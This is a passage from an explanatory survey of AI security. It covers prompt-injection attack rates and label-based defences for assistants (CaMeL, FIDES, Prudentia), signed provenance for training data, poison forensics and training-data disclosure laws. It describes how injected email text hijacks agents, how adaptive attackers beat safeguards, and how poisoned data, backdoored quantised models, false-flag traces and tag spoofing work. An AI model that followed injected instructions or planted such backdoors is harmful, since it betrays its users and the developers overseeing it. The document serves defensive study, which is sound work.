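By September 2026, models scored very well against fixed attacks. The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks collected from public contests, and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario succeeds. OpenAI reports 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, and 0.1 per cent for a single attempt. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different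 safeguards, so their results are only roughly comparable.

Even the lowest of these attack success rates matters at the scale of email. If the 0.1 per cent rate held outside the laboratory, a message that reached a million assistants would hijack about a thousand of them.

Anthropic also published tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to improve its attacks. For coding and computer use, the attacker trained on the very scenarios used in the test, which is more help than a real attacker would normally have. For web browsing, Anthropic reused attacks that people had developed against an older Claude model. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.1:

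| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success, extra safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like a possible cyberattack, a classifier passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, every success of the stronger attacker came through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Fable 5.1 may be that robust, or the requests that the classifier let through may have been the milder ones. The distinction hardly matters to a customer, because the product includes the older model. The stronger attacker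 succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 5, and some of those successes came through Opus 5 itself.

An attack success rate of zero can also be short-lived. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed, even without safeguards. Seven months later, the stronger attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario against newer models. The tests may not have used the same scenarios, but an attacker trained for longer can evidently succeed where earlier attacks failed.

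In the February figures for computer use, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rose from 17.8 per cent with one attempt to 78.6 per cent with 200. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, that chance would have reached 98 per cent after only 20 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and the average does not show which ones a given user faces.

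### Keeping the labels outside the model

The other family of defences limits what a model can do if it is fooled. Its two best-known systems, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, date from 2025. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern. One model plans the work and doesn't see untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program between them keeps the provenance record outside both models, so text in an email can't change it.

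In CaMeL, the planning model receives only the birdwatcher's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches three emails, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to Anna. An interpreter then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter makes the tool calls and stores whatever the quarantined model extracts, so an injected instruction cannot reach the planner. The system reads the stranger's email only after the plan is complete. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), only calls that the planner chose without seeing the outside data can run, provided that the quarantined model does not influence which steps come next.

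Every value gets a label. In FIDES, the label records whether the value is trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and who may read it. CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, record a value's sources and its permitted readers. The birdwatcher's request is trusted. Suppose the three emails come from her sister, the club secretary and the stranger. All three are untrusted in this example, and the permitted readers of each are its sender and the birdwatcher.

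**Carrying the labels along.** When the program combines two values, the result takes the more cautious label on both counts. If $i$ stands for trust and $R$ for the set of permitted readers, then

$$(i_1, R_1)\sqcup(i_2, R_2) = (\max(i_1,i_2),\; R_1\cap R_2),$$

where U counts as greater than T. Anything made partly from untrusted text is thus untrusted, and only people entitled to read all the ingredients may read the mixture. The summary draws on all three emails, so it is untrusted, and the only person entitled to read all of them is the birdwatcher. FIDES applies this rule to everything a language model writes, because it has no precise way to tell which parts of its input influenced the answer. The rule is cautious and sometimes too strict. A summary that ignored the stranger's email entirely would still inherit its label.

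Before each consequential action, the program checks it against a policy. FIDES has two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if the decision to make it is based entirely on trusted data. The permitted-readers policy allows a message only if every recipient may already read its contents. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a message that satisfies either policy. The summary for Anna fails the permitted-readers policy because she received none of the emails. But the program sends it because it passes the trusted-action policy, since the birdwatcher asked for the message and named Anna before anyone opened an email.

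The stranger's sentence can now do little harm. The quarantined model reads it and may well follow it, but can only write text. The planner in CaMeL never sees it. FIDES lets its planner open an email, but then treats everything the planner decides afterwards as untrusted. If the planner then asked to forward the club's message to the stranger, the request would fail the trusted-action policy because of the untrusted email, and the permitted-readers policy because the stranger may not read the club's message. The program would also refuse to send the summary to Anna from that point on, so a planner that opens an email unnecessarily can block the user's task as well as the attack.

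The refusal depends only on the label, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing from rewording the sentence 200 times. This comes close to the check on every access that Papernot found missing from machine learning.

The labels are needed even when the two models are separated. Suppose the birdwatcher had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address given in Anna's latest email. The plan would be fixed, but the quarantined model would have to find the address, and an injected sentence could make it return the wrong one. The assistant would then send the summary to the attacker while following the plan exactly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an injected prompt could not alter the subject or body of the message, and the address kept the untrusted label of the email it came from. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the message.

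FIDES controls where data goes directly, but not what an observer could infer from the assistant's choices. If an assistant posts a public message only when the mailbox contains a job offer, anyone who sees the message can learn about the offer without reading it. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would require forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the assistant had read anything private.

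### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark whose original version has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, pairing each task with every attack in the same setting. They compared an unprotected assistant, one with labels and policy checks but no hidden variables or quarantined model, and the full FIDES. The percentages below are the share of tasks each completed when there was no attack.

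| | No protection | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The protection came from the policy checks. With them switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, about as many as a much simpler defence that asks the model at the start which tools it needs and removes the rest. FIDES adds usefulness by hiding untrusted text from the planner, which lets it complete some tasks that the checks alone would block. The gain was modest with GPT-4o. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the simpler assistant, because the policies already allowed most of those tasks and GPT-4o handled the hidden variables badly.

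The zeros exclude three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful. Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading the transcripts. They discounted attacks that the policy had blocked, but also some actions that it permits, such as sending a Slack message that contains no link and reveals nothing private. A stranger could still cause such a message to be sent, which is not a harm under the policy.

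AgentDojo does not provide labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clean test of the checking mechanism, but the labels fitted the attacks exactly, and nobody has a list of the fields that attackers will use in a real mailbox. In one banking task, the assistant had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. Without opening the untrusted descriptions, it judged a transaction suspicious by its large amount and changed the password. The policy allowed this because amounts were labelled as trusted. If a stranger can choose the amount of a payment, they can influence that decision through a trusted field.

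The usual objection to this family is that it reduces the number of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30 per cent for systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, and the loss in the GPT-4o averages above is slightly larger. Part of this loss is temporary. Hiding text behind variables lowered FIDES's completion rate by 24 percentage points even without policy checks, partly because GPT-4o confused the variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating assistants, also expects the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

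A better model cannot recover the rest, because some tasks conflict with the policy. Many of the banking failures came from requests to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to refuse.

### When the task is to do what the email says

People often want an assistant to act on text that someone else wrote, such as by paying a bill, fixing the fault described in a customer's report, or working through a colleague's to-do list. In AgentDojo, the right steps depend on the contents of the data in 44 per cent of banking tasks and 43 per cent of Slack tasks, but only 5 per cent of office tasks. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that ignores every third-party instruction should therefore do badly on it.

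Costa and colleagues propose letting the planner see a very small amount of untrusted information. Suppose the birdwatcher asks the assistant to check her emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. That answer carries a single bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to see it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the names, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A policy can likewise allow the planner to see a choice from a short list of permitted actions.

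This keeps the stranger from inventing a new action, but he can still trigger the permitted one. Anyone who can email the birdwatcher can put an appointment in her calendar and choose its details. That is probably acceptable for a calendar, which people already fill with invitations from others, but it would not be for payments, where a single yes-or-no answer can decide whether money is sent. The experiments did not include the restricted answers, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

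Kolluri and colleagues took another approach with Prudentia, an assistant built on top of FIDES that can ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, she can read and endorse the email once, and the assistant will then trust it and complete all ten. Without endorsement, she would have to approve ten separate actions. But endorsement relies on the user to judge the text's provenance, and she may be in a hurry. If she overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the assistant gives it the same authority as her own request, and the guarantee no longer covers it.

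Kolluri and colleagues also dispute how researchers have measured the usefulness lost to protection. They argue that published comparisons set a protected assistant that never asks for permission against an unprotected one that implicitly has permission for everything. Real assistants commonly ask before they do anything consequential. Under that rule, an unprotected assistant running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 59.1 per cent for Prudentia. Over the whole benchmark, the unprotected assistant needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

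This is a good reply when the alternative is constant interruption. People who face many approval requests start to click "yes" without reading, so a system that asks less often may also get more careful answers. The reply is weaker for products that have stopped asking. By September 2026, Anthropic's coding assistant ran by default in "auto mode", which relies on the company's probes and a classifier to catch dangerous actions. The realistic alternative to a policy is then a classifier that usually detects attacks, rather than an unprotected assistant that asks about every step. The policy always enforces its rules, but it sometimes blocks legitimate work.

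Prudentia did best on tasks that didn't require it to read untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark in which an assistant uses imitation versions of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab, attacks diverted the unprotected assistant in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. With o3-mini on the imitation Reddit, it finished 58 per cent of them, compared with 25 per cent for the unprotected assistant, which the injected text often confused. But every task was to upvote a post or add a comment, which the assistant could do without knowing what the post said, so the results don't show how well it would handle a task that depends on untrusted text, such as paying a bill.

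### Who writes the policies, and what the labels miss

Someone has to decide which tools are consequential, which arguments must come from a trusted source, and who may read each document. Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo, but a company with hundreds of tools would have to classify each of them. A mistake can make a policy too loose, which lets an attack through, or so strict that people learn to work around it.

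Some systems have a language model write the rules that the program enforces. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence, includes two of them. Progent uses a second model to derive policies from the user's request, and DRIFT uses one to plan the sequence of steps. Using a model saves labour, but the program then enforces the model's errors too. FIDES avoids that risk by using fixed policies that people write and check in advance.

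Even a perfect policy would not guarantee an accurate summary. The stranger could use his email to make the quarantined model leave out the club's message or return an empty summary, and the program would still send the result to Anna. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the contents of a message to be trusted as well. That would stop the manipulation, but it would also rule out summarising any email from outside. If a page contains a false claim and no instruction, the labels record that the claim came from an untrusted source, but the assistant can still repeat it.

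The label also has to stay with the text when one assistant passes it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an instruction that an attacker has stored in a database. One assistant retrieves it and passes the result to a second assistant, which coordinates the work. If the second assistant trusted everything it received from the first, it would also trust the attacker's instruction. The extended version of CaMeL therefore treats the database text as untrusted at both stages.

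Finally, the labels are only as reliable as the evidence used to assign them. FIDES and CaMeL assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't protect against a malicious tool description. A developer who wants the assistant to act on the club secretary's emails could mark her as a trusted sender, and mail servers can check that a message comes from the domain in its sender address. But if an attacker has taken over her account, the attacker's messages will pass that check and be labelled as trusted.

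## Signed data records and tracing a failure to its source

An email assistant's labels depend on evidence about who sent each message. A developer who trains a model needs similar evidence about every file in the training set, and that evidence has to survive each copy and edit. Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft designed VAMP for this purpose and describe it in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. VAMP adapts AMP, an earlier system that lets publishers sign their pictures, videos and audio.

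### Who signs what

In VAMP, every dataset, program and model has a manifest. Its main fields hold an identifier, the address of a master copy, the file's encoding, a copyright notice, hashes of the contents, and pointers to the manifests of the object's sources. The hashes cover labels as well as data, so altering a caption invalidates them. Stokes and colleagues kept AMP's fields unchanged. The main fields don't record how the data was collected or who wrote the labels.

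For the kestrel picture, the manifests could form the chain below. VAMP's own account starts with the dataset, but AMP already covers the photograph.

| Object | Who signs its manifest | What the hashes cover | Where the manifest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The birdwatcher | The picture file | Nowhere |
| Dataset | The dataset project | Pictures and captions | Her manifest and those of the other photographers |
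| Resized copies | The developer | The smaller pictures and their captions | The dataset's manifest |
| Training software | Its publisher | Code and packages | Any components it includes |
| Trained model | The developer | Parameters and structure | The resized copies and the software |

Before training, the developer verifies the manifests of the data and the software. With a large dataset, the training program can instead check each minibatch (a small group of examples processed together) when reading it. The developer then needs a separate set of hashes for every minibatch size they might try.

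Suppose a wildlife charity downloads the finished model. It checks the signature on the model's manifest with the developer's public key, relying on a certificate authority to confirm whose key that is. Then it recalculates the hash of the model file and compares it with the one in the manifest. It can also follow the pointers to earlier manifests and check their signatures, but to recalculate the hashes in them it needs the training data, which most developers of large models don't release. Even with the data, the charity would have only the developer's signed statement that the model learned from it, and confirming that would mean repeating the training exactly.

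VAMP also writes each manifest, or its hash, to a public ledger that preserves the order of publication. Without the ledger, a signer could backdate a manifest by changing the clock on his computer.

### Four attacks on the chain

Stokes and colleagues report no experiments with attacks, so the analysis below is based on the design. In an earlier version of the paper, they assume that the operating systems, software tools, ledger and certificate authorities are all secure.

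Suppose an intruder gets into the developer's storage after the data is signed and adds a small patch to 500 kestrel pictures. Their hashes no longer match the manifest, so the training program rejects them. If the intruder also edits the hashes, the signature check fails. Checking the data only on the day it arrives doesn't protect against someone who breaks in a week later, so *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) recommends checking files every time a program loads them. It cites the case of an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

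Frequent checks take time. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds, compared with 34 seconds to save it. Their tool hashes on the GPUs used for training, making authentication up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets than their CPU baseline. An insider could still tamper with a model before anyone signs it, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on publication.

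Suppose a stranger buys a birdwatcher's lapsed domain and serves a different picture from the same address. If the dataset project recorded a hash of the original picture in its signed manifest, the new file won't match and the downloader will discard it. The same check would also reject a harmless resized copy of the original.

An attacker might submit poisoned pictures in the name of a natural history museum. He cannot produce the museum's signature without its key, so verification fails. But the developer has to reject unsigned files, or the attacker can leave out the signature. The developer must also know which name to expect on the certificate, or a certificate issued to a museum with a similar name might pass.

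All three defences fail if an attacker steals the signing key. The Coalition for Secure AI describes short-lived certificates, such as those issued by the open-source signing service Sigstore, as an emerging solution. A stolen key is less useful if it works only briefly, but an attacker who takes over the signer's login could still obtain a new one.

An attacker can make poisoned pictures, hash them, and sign the manifest with a genuine certificate in his own name. VAMP misses this attack because the files haven't changed since he signed them, so every check succeeds. It would also miss harmless programs uploaded to plant a backdoor in a malware detector, or training answers from a model with a hidden preference, if their authors signed them.

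VAMP addresses the kinds of poisoning the paper describes, in which insiders alter the training data or outsiders change it in transit. The title's claim to prevent poisoning is broader. VAMP avoids the false alarms of statistical detectors because it never judges whether the data is harmful.

A signature still lets the developer hold the signer responsible for a false record. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating each signed record as a claim by a named party. Users decide which parties to trust, and trust a party less after one of its claims proves false. Losing trust matters to a museum with a reputation to protect, but not to an attacker who can get a new identity for free. Sybil attacks exploit this weakness.

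### Test sets that hide the damage

Signing the test set is optional in VAMP. It deserves a higher priority, because a developer who sees a good test score may decide not to look for poison.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, 100 of them of juvenile kestrels. Poisoned training data has taught the bird model to call every juvenile kestrel a sparrowhawk, but it gets everything else right. It scores 99 per cent, and its errors are all on juvenile kestrels, which points to the problem. If the attacker changes the captions of those 100 test pictures to "sparrowhawk", the poisoned model scores 100 per cent and a perfect model scores 99, so a developer choosing between them by score would pick the poisoned one.

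A signed manifest would expose the changed captions and show whether the attacker had deleted the 100 pictures. It would not help if the captions were already false when the curator signed them.

A test can also mislead without anyone tampering with it. The NSA tells developers to keep training, development and evaluation sets free of overlap, since a model may have memorised the answers to questions it saw in training. In a security test, this makes a model look safer than it is. If a share $c$ of the test attacks leaked into the training data, and the model learned to resist exactly those, then

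$$\text{measured attack success} = (1-c)\,p,$$

where $p$ is the success rate of new attacks. With half the test leaked and a true rate of 30 per cent, the developer would measure 15 per cent. Researchers publish lists of prompt injections in papers and code repositories, so an ordinary crawl can cause such a leak. A developer may also train on published attacks deliberately, which is sensible as long as the test uses different ones.

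Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. The NSA suggests fuzzy matching and clustering to find near-duplicates within training data, and a developer could use the same methods to compare training data with a test. Provenance records can help with leaks that are hard to recognise from the text. VAMP can record that a training set and a test set are parts of one original dataset. A reliable crawl date earlier than the test's publication would rule out a leak from the published version. An evaluator could also keep the questions secret but publish a hash of them in advance, so that outsiders could later check that nobody had changed the test.

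The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that model producers sign their test scores. This would stop others from altering a score, but a producer could still sign one from a leaked test.

### What the standards offer

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released tools for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It followed in June with a signature format, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes. An OMS signature covers a list of files and their hashes, which can include datasets as well as a model's parameters and settings. The format did not yet include richer details, such as the sources of the training data, though these were planned. A valid signature therefore shows who released a model but not what it learned from.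 The format also accepts keys without a certificate, in which case users need another way to identify the key's owner.

The Coalition for Secure AI divides adoption into three levels. An organisation first signs its files, then links each model's signature to the signatures of the components used to make it, and finally adds structured training records that software can check against a policy. VAMP's pointers already provided the second level's links in 2021, while the OMS format of June 2025 mainly served the first level.

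Content Credentials could supply the birdwatcher's signature, the first link in the kestrel picture's provenance chain. Stokes and colleagues describe two related media projects. One tracks an image from the camera through editing, and the other, whose members include the BBC and *The New York Times*, protects it between publication and display. Stokes and colleagues hoped that the C2PA standard, which underlies Content Credentials, would be extended to machine learning. The NSA's guidance gives no figures on how many pictures carry the credentials.

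That guidance appeared in May 2025. The accompanying alert, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance but does not require them to follow it. One of the guidance's stricter recommendations is that developers verify the training database's certificate whenever a training run opens it, and abort the run and audit the data if the check fails. The guidance also advises users to consider demanding formal certification from suppliers that their data and models are free of known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known compromised data, an honest supplier could give it for data containing undiscovered poison.

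### What people actually sign

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has integrated the same signing format.

Records elsewhere are much less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Only 7.1 per cent of the descriptions listed training datasets, and 29.6 per cent listed a base model. Anyone can type these plain declarations, so the share of models with signed records of their training data is presumably lower.

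Ordinary software has had signing tools for much longer, but few programmers use them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that 9.65 per cent of 399,520 code changes people submitted from their own computers were correctly signed. Just over half of the changes it set aside, which came from bots or GitHub's website, were correctly signed. GitHub automatically signs changes made on its website. Dataset signing would probably also spread faster if platforms did it for their users.

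People may not run the model that the developer signed. Many download a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that whoever makes the copy could insert a backdoor and still give the result a valid signature, which is another case of the fourth attack. A user could catch this by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, if that person had recorded every setting.

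Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in a common format for quantised models. None recorded enough information to repeat the conversion, partly because the format has no field for details such as the compiler. Four repositories disclosed more than most, but Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of their main 4-bit files from the published information. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly. Without those settings, an honest copy fails to match the reproduced file, just as a backdoored one does. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it is not the default.

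None of these figures counts how often users verify the signatures that do exist.

### Finding the records behind one wrong answer

If a signed but poisoned file gets into training, the developer may learn of it only when the model fails. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from one such failure and searches for the training records that caused it. The method does not use the records' sources until it has found the suspect ones, whereas Baracaldo and colleagues used each record's source to filter data before training.

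Suppose the bird model identifies a kestrel with a yellow sticker beside it as a sparrowhawk. The developer first estimates how each training picture affected the model's parameters. A program calculates how the parameters would change if the model were made to give every answer equal probability on that picture, as though it had learned nothing from it. Pictures poisoned for the same purpose tend to change the parameters in similar ways, so the program can sort all the pictures into two clusters by their effects.

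It then tests whether the wrong answer depends on each cluster. Retraining without a cluster would be slow, so the program adjusts the existing model until it has approximately forgotten that cluster but still performs well on the rest. If $x_a$ is the picture with the sticker, $y_a$ the wrong answer, $F$ the original model and $F^-$ the adjusted one, the cluster counts as innocent when

$$\ell(F(x_a),y_a)\;\ge\;\ell(F^-(x_a),y_a).$$

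The loss $\ell$ is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer, so the condition means that the model is at least as confident in its mistake without the cluster as with it. The program sets the innocent cluster aside, divides the remaining pictures again, and stops when it can remove no more clusters.

In one test on small photographs, the average loss for the wrong answer was 0.09, equivalent to a probability of about 91 per cent. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98 per cent), while forgetting the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1 per cent).

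Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. On average, at least 98.4 per cent of the records flagged in each test were poisoned, and the method found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned records. The slowest trace, through 2.6 million face pictures, took about three and a half hours on one machine and 50 minutes on five. For the malware backdoor designed by Severi and colleagues, 99.2 per cent of the files the method flagged were poisoned, compared with 2.1 per cent of those flagged by an existing backdoor detector adapted to the task. The tracing method has the advantage of starting with an input on which the attack worked, so it doesn't have to guess the trigger.

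Even these error rates could harm honest suppliers. If 5,000 of 50,000 training pictures were poisoned, the photograph test results imply that the method would miss about 55 poisoned pictures and flag about 25 innocent ones. A developer should therefore look for a supplier with many flagged records before accusing anyone.

The method needs the complete training set, the model, the training procedure, and the exact input and output of the failure. It identifies training records, so the developer also needs a reliable log of who supplied each one. Shan and colleagues describe making such logs tamper-resistant as an open problem. VAMP's manifests would help. Although a signature did not stop the fourth attack, it would link the poisoned file to its author's key. If the author had used a throwaway identity, the developer could trace the file no further than that identity.

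In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates, so a developer has no shared training set to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for the malicious participants instead.

### Misleading the trace

An attacker who expects an investigation can add harmless "helper" records designed to fall between the poisoned and clean clusters. Shan and colleagues state in their summary that the most effective countermeasure lowered accuracy by less than 4 per cent, but in their detailed figures for the face-recognition test, 10,000 helper records reduced the share of flagged records that were poisoned from 99.8 to 94.1 per cent. With those helpers, the attack also succeeded only 21 per cent of the time instead of nearly always, and with 15,000 it stopped working.

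A more serious danger is what Shan and colleagues call a "false flag" attack, in which someone crafts an input so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier. They did not test this, but they expect it to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data. They still want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. An attacker could also submit poisoned data through a stolen account, in which case the trace would find the right records but the log would attribute them to the account's owner.

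### A model that names its own sources

Tracing every record in this way would be much harder for a large language model. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, prepare for the investigation during training and trace only to whole datasets. Each dataset gets a tag. The model trains on every example in its ordinary form and again in a debug form, in which a special token comes before the question and the dataset's tag follows the answer. The combined loss is

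$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight the debug form receives. Afterwards, a developer who puts the token before a question gets an answer followed by a tag. Users who don't add the token see only the answer.

Mo and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including medical conversations, harmful requests and facts about invented authors. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the right tag about 96 per cent of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, trained to recognise the datasets, did slightly better, at about 98 per cent.

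DebugLM had an advantage when the answers were single letters, because the competing methods then had almost no text to match, while DebugLM had the question as input. It also did better when an answer combined two sources, naming both in over 99 per cent of cases, compared with about 95 per cent for the classifier. But Mo and colleagues drew ten outputs per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere among them, so wrong tags did not lower the score.

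These results show that the model can recognise which dataset a question and answer resemble, but not that the dataset caused the answer. In an attack, the dataset that caused an answer can be different from the one it resembles. A student model can come to prefer owls by training on lists of numbers, but a question about its favourite animal looks nothing like those lists. Poison hidden among medical conversations might likewise affect answers on another subject. Mo and colleagues did not test any such case, so DebugLM is better suited to ordinary debugging than to finding an attacker.

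The developer must also tag every example before training, since nobody can add the tags to a finished model. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. A single tag for a whole web crawl would reveal little about which page caused a failure.

Mo and colleagues warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone fine-tunes the model to report false tags. An attacker who controls the labels before training could get the same result by filing their data under another supplier's name. Signing the datasets and the finished model would protect against anyone without the keys, but not against a publisher who falsified the tags before signing.

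### The cost of removing what the trace finds

Retraining without the suspect data is practical for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it could mean repeating most of the original computation. Some methods provably remove records without full retraining, but Shan and colleagues rejected them for tracing because these methods need a lot of computation and work less well as the number of records grows. Their own shortcut is faster but doesn't guarantee removal, and they used it to test suspicions, not to repair models.

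DebugLM can suppress a dataset's influence without retraining. During training, the model also learns to refuse a question when the debug token and the tag of that question's dataset come before it. In tests, the models refused nearly all questions from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others. However, the developer must add the token and tag to every prompt, and the model's parameters still contain whatever it learned. Refusal also applies to the whole dataset, so if a few hundred poisoned answers were hidden among the medical conversations, blocking that dataset would block the good medical answers too. Finer tags would reduce this loss, but only if the developer had recorded the sources in that much detail before training.

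## Training-data disclosure, and whether weak provenance helps developers or attackers

A developer who records the source of every training example can still keep that record private, but California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) and the European Union's AI Act now require developers to publish part of it. Neither disclosure rule is mainly meant to prevent poisoning, but developers' responses to them give some idea of how useful a weak record is to developers and how useful a public one would be to attackers.

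### California's twelve items

AB 2013 became law in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California has had to post a summary of its training data online, if the system came out in 2022 or later. The summary must cover twelve items, listed in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, when they collected the data and when they first used it. They must state whether they bought or licensed the datasets, cleaned or modified them, or used synthetic data. The remaining items cover the data's purpose, quantity and type, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information.

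The law counts testing and fine-tuning as training, so it covers test sets too. But it doesn't require developers to explain how they checked a source or protected the data from tampering. It requires a "high-level summary" without defining "high-level" (Crowell & Moring, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, 2025). It also sets no penalty of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

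Elon Musk's company xAI sued California three days before the deadline. Its complaint argued that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

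According to Popular AI, xAI argued on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI's argument is about competitors, but a list that helped them find data would also help attackers choose where to plant malicious pages.

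Supporters of the law also make a safety argument. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from a US policy group, states that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using models to develop weapons of mass destruction. It adds that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed such data without seeing what the training data contains. That is true, but a high-level summary would not show whether the data had been removed.

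### The European template

The EU's rule, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, is more specific. It requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the training content, even if the models are open-source. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form requires more detail about some kinds of data than others.

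| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of the public data in its medium, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and in which medium |
| Other private datasets | Names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
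| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which products |
| Output of other models | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |

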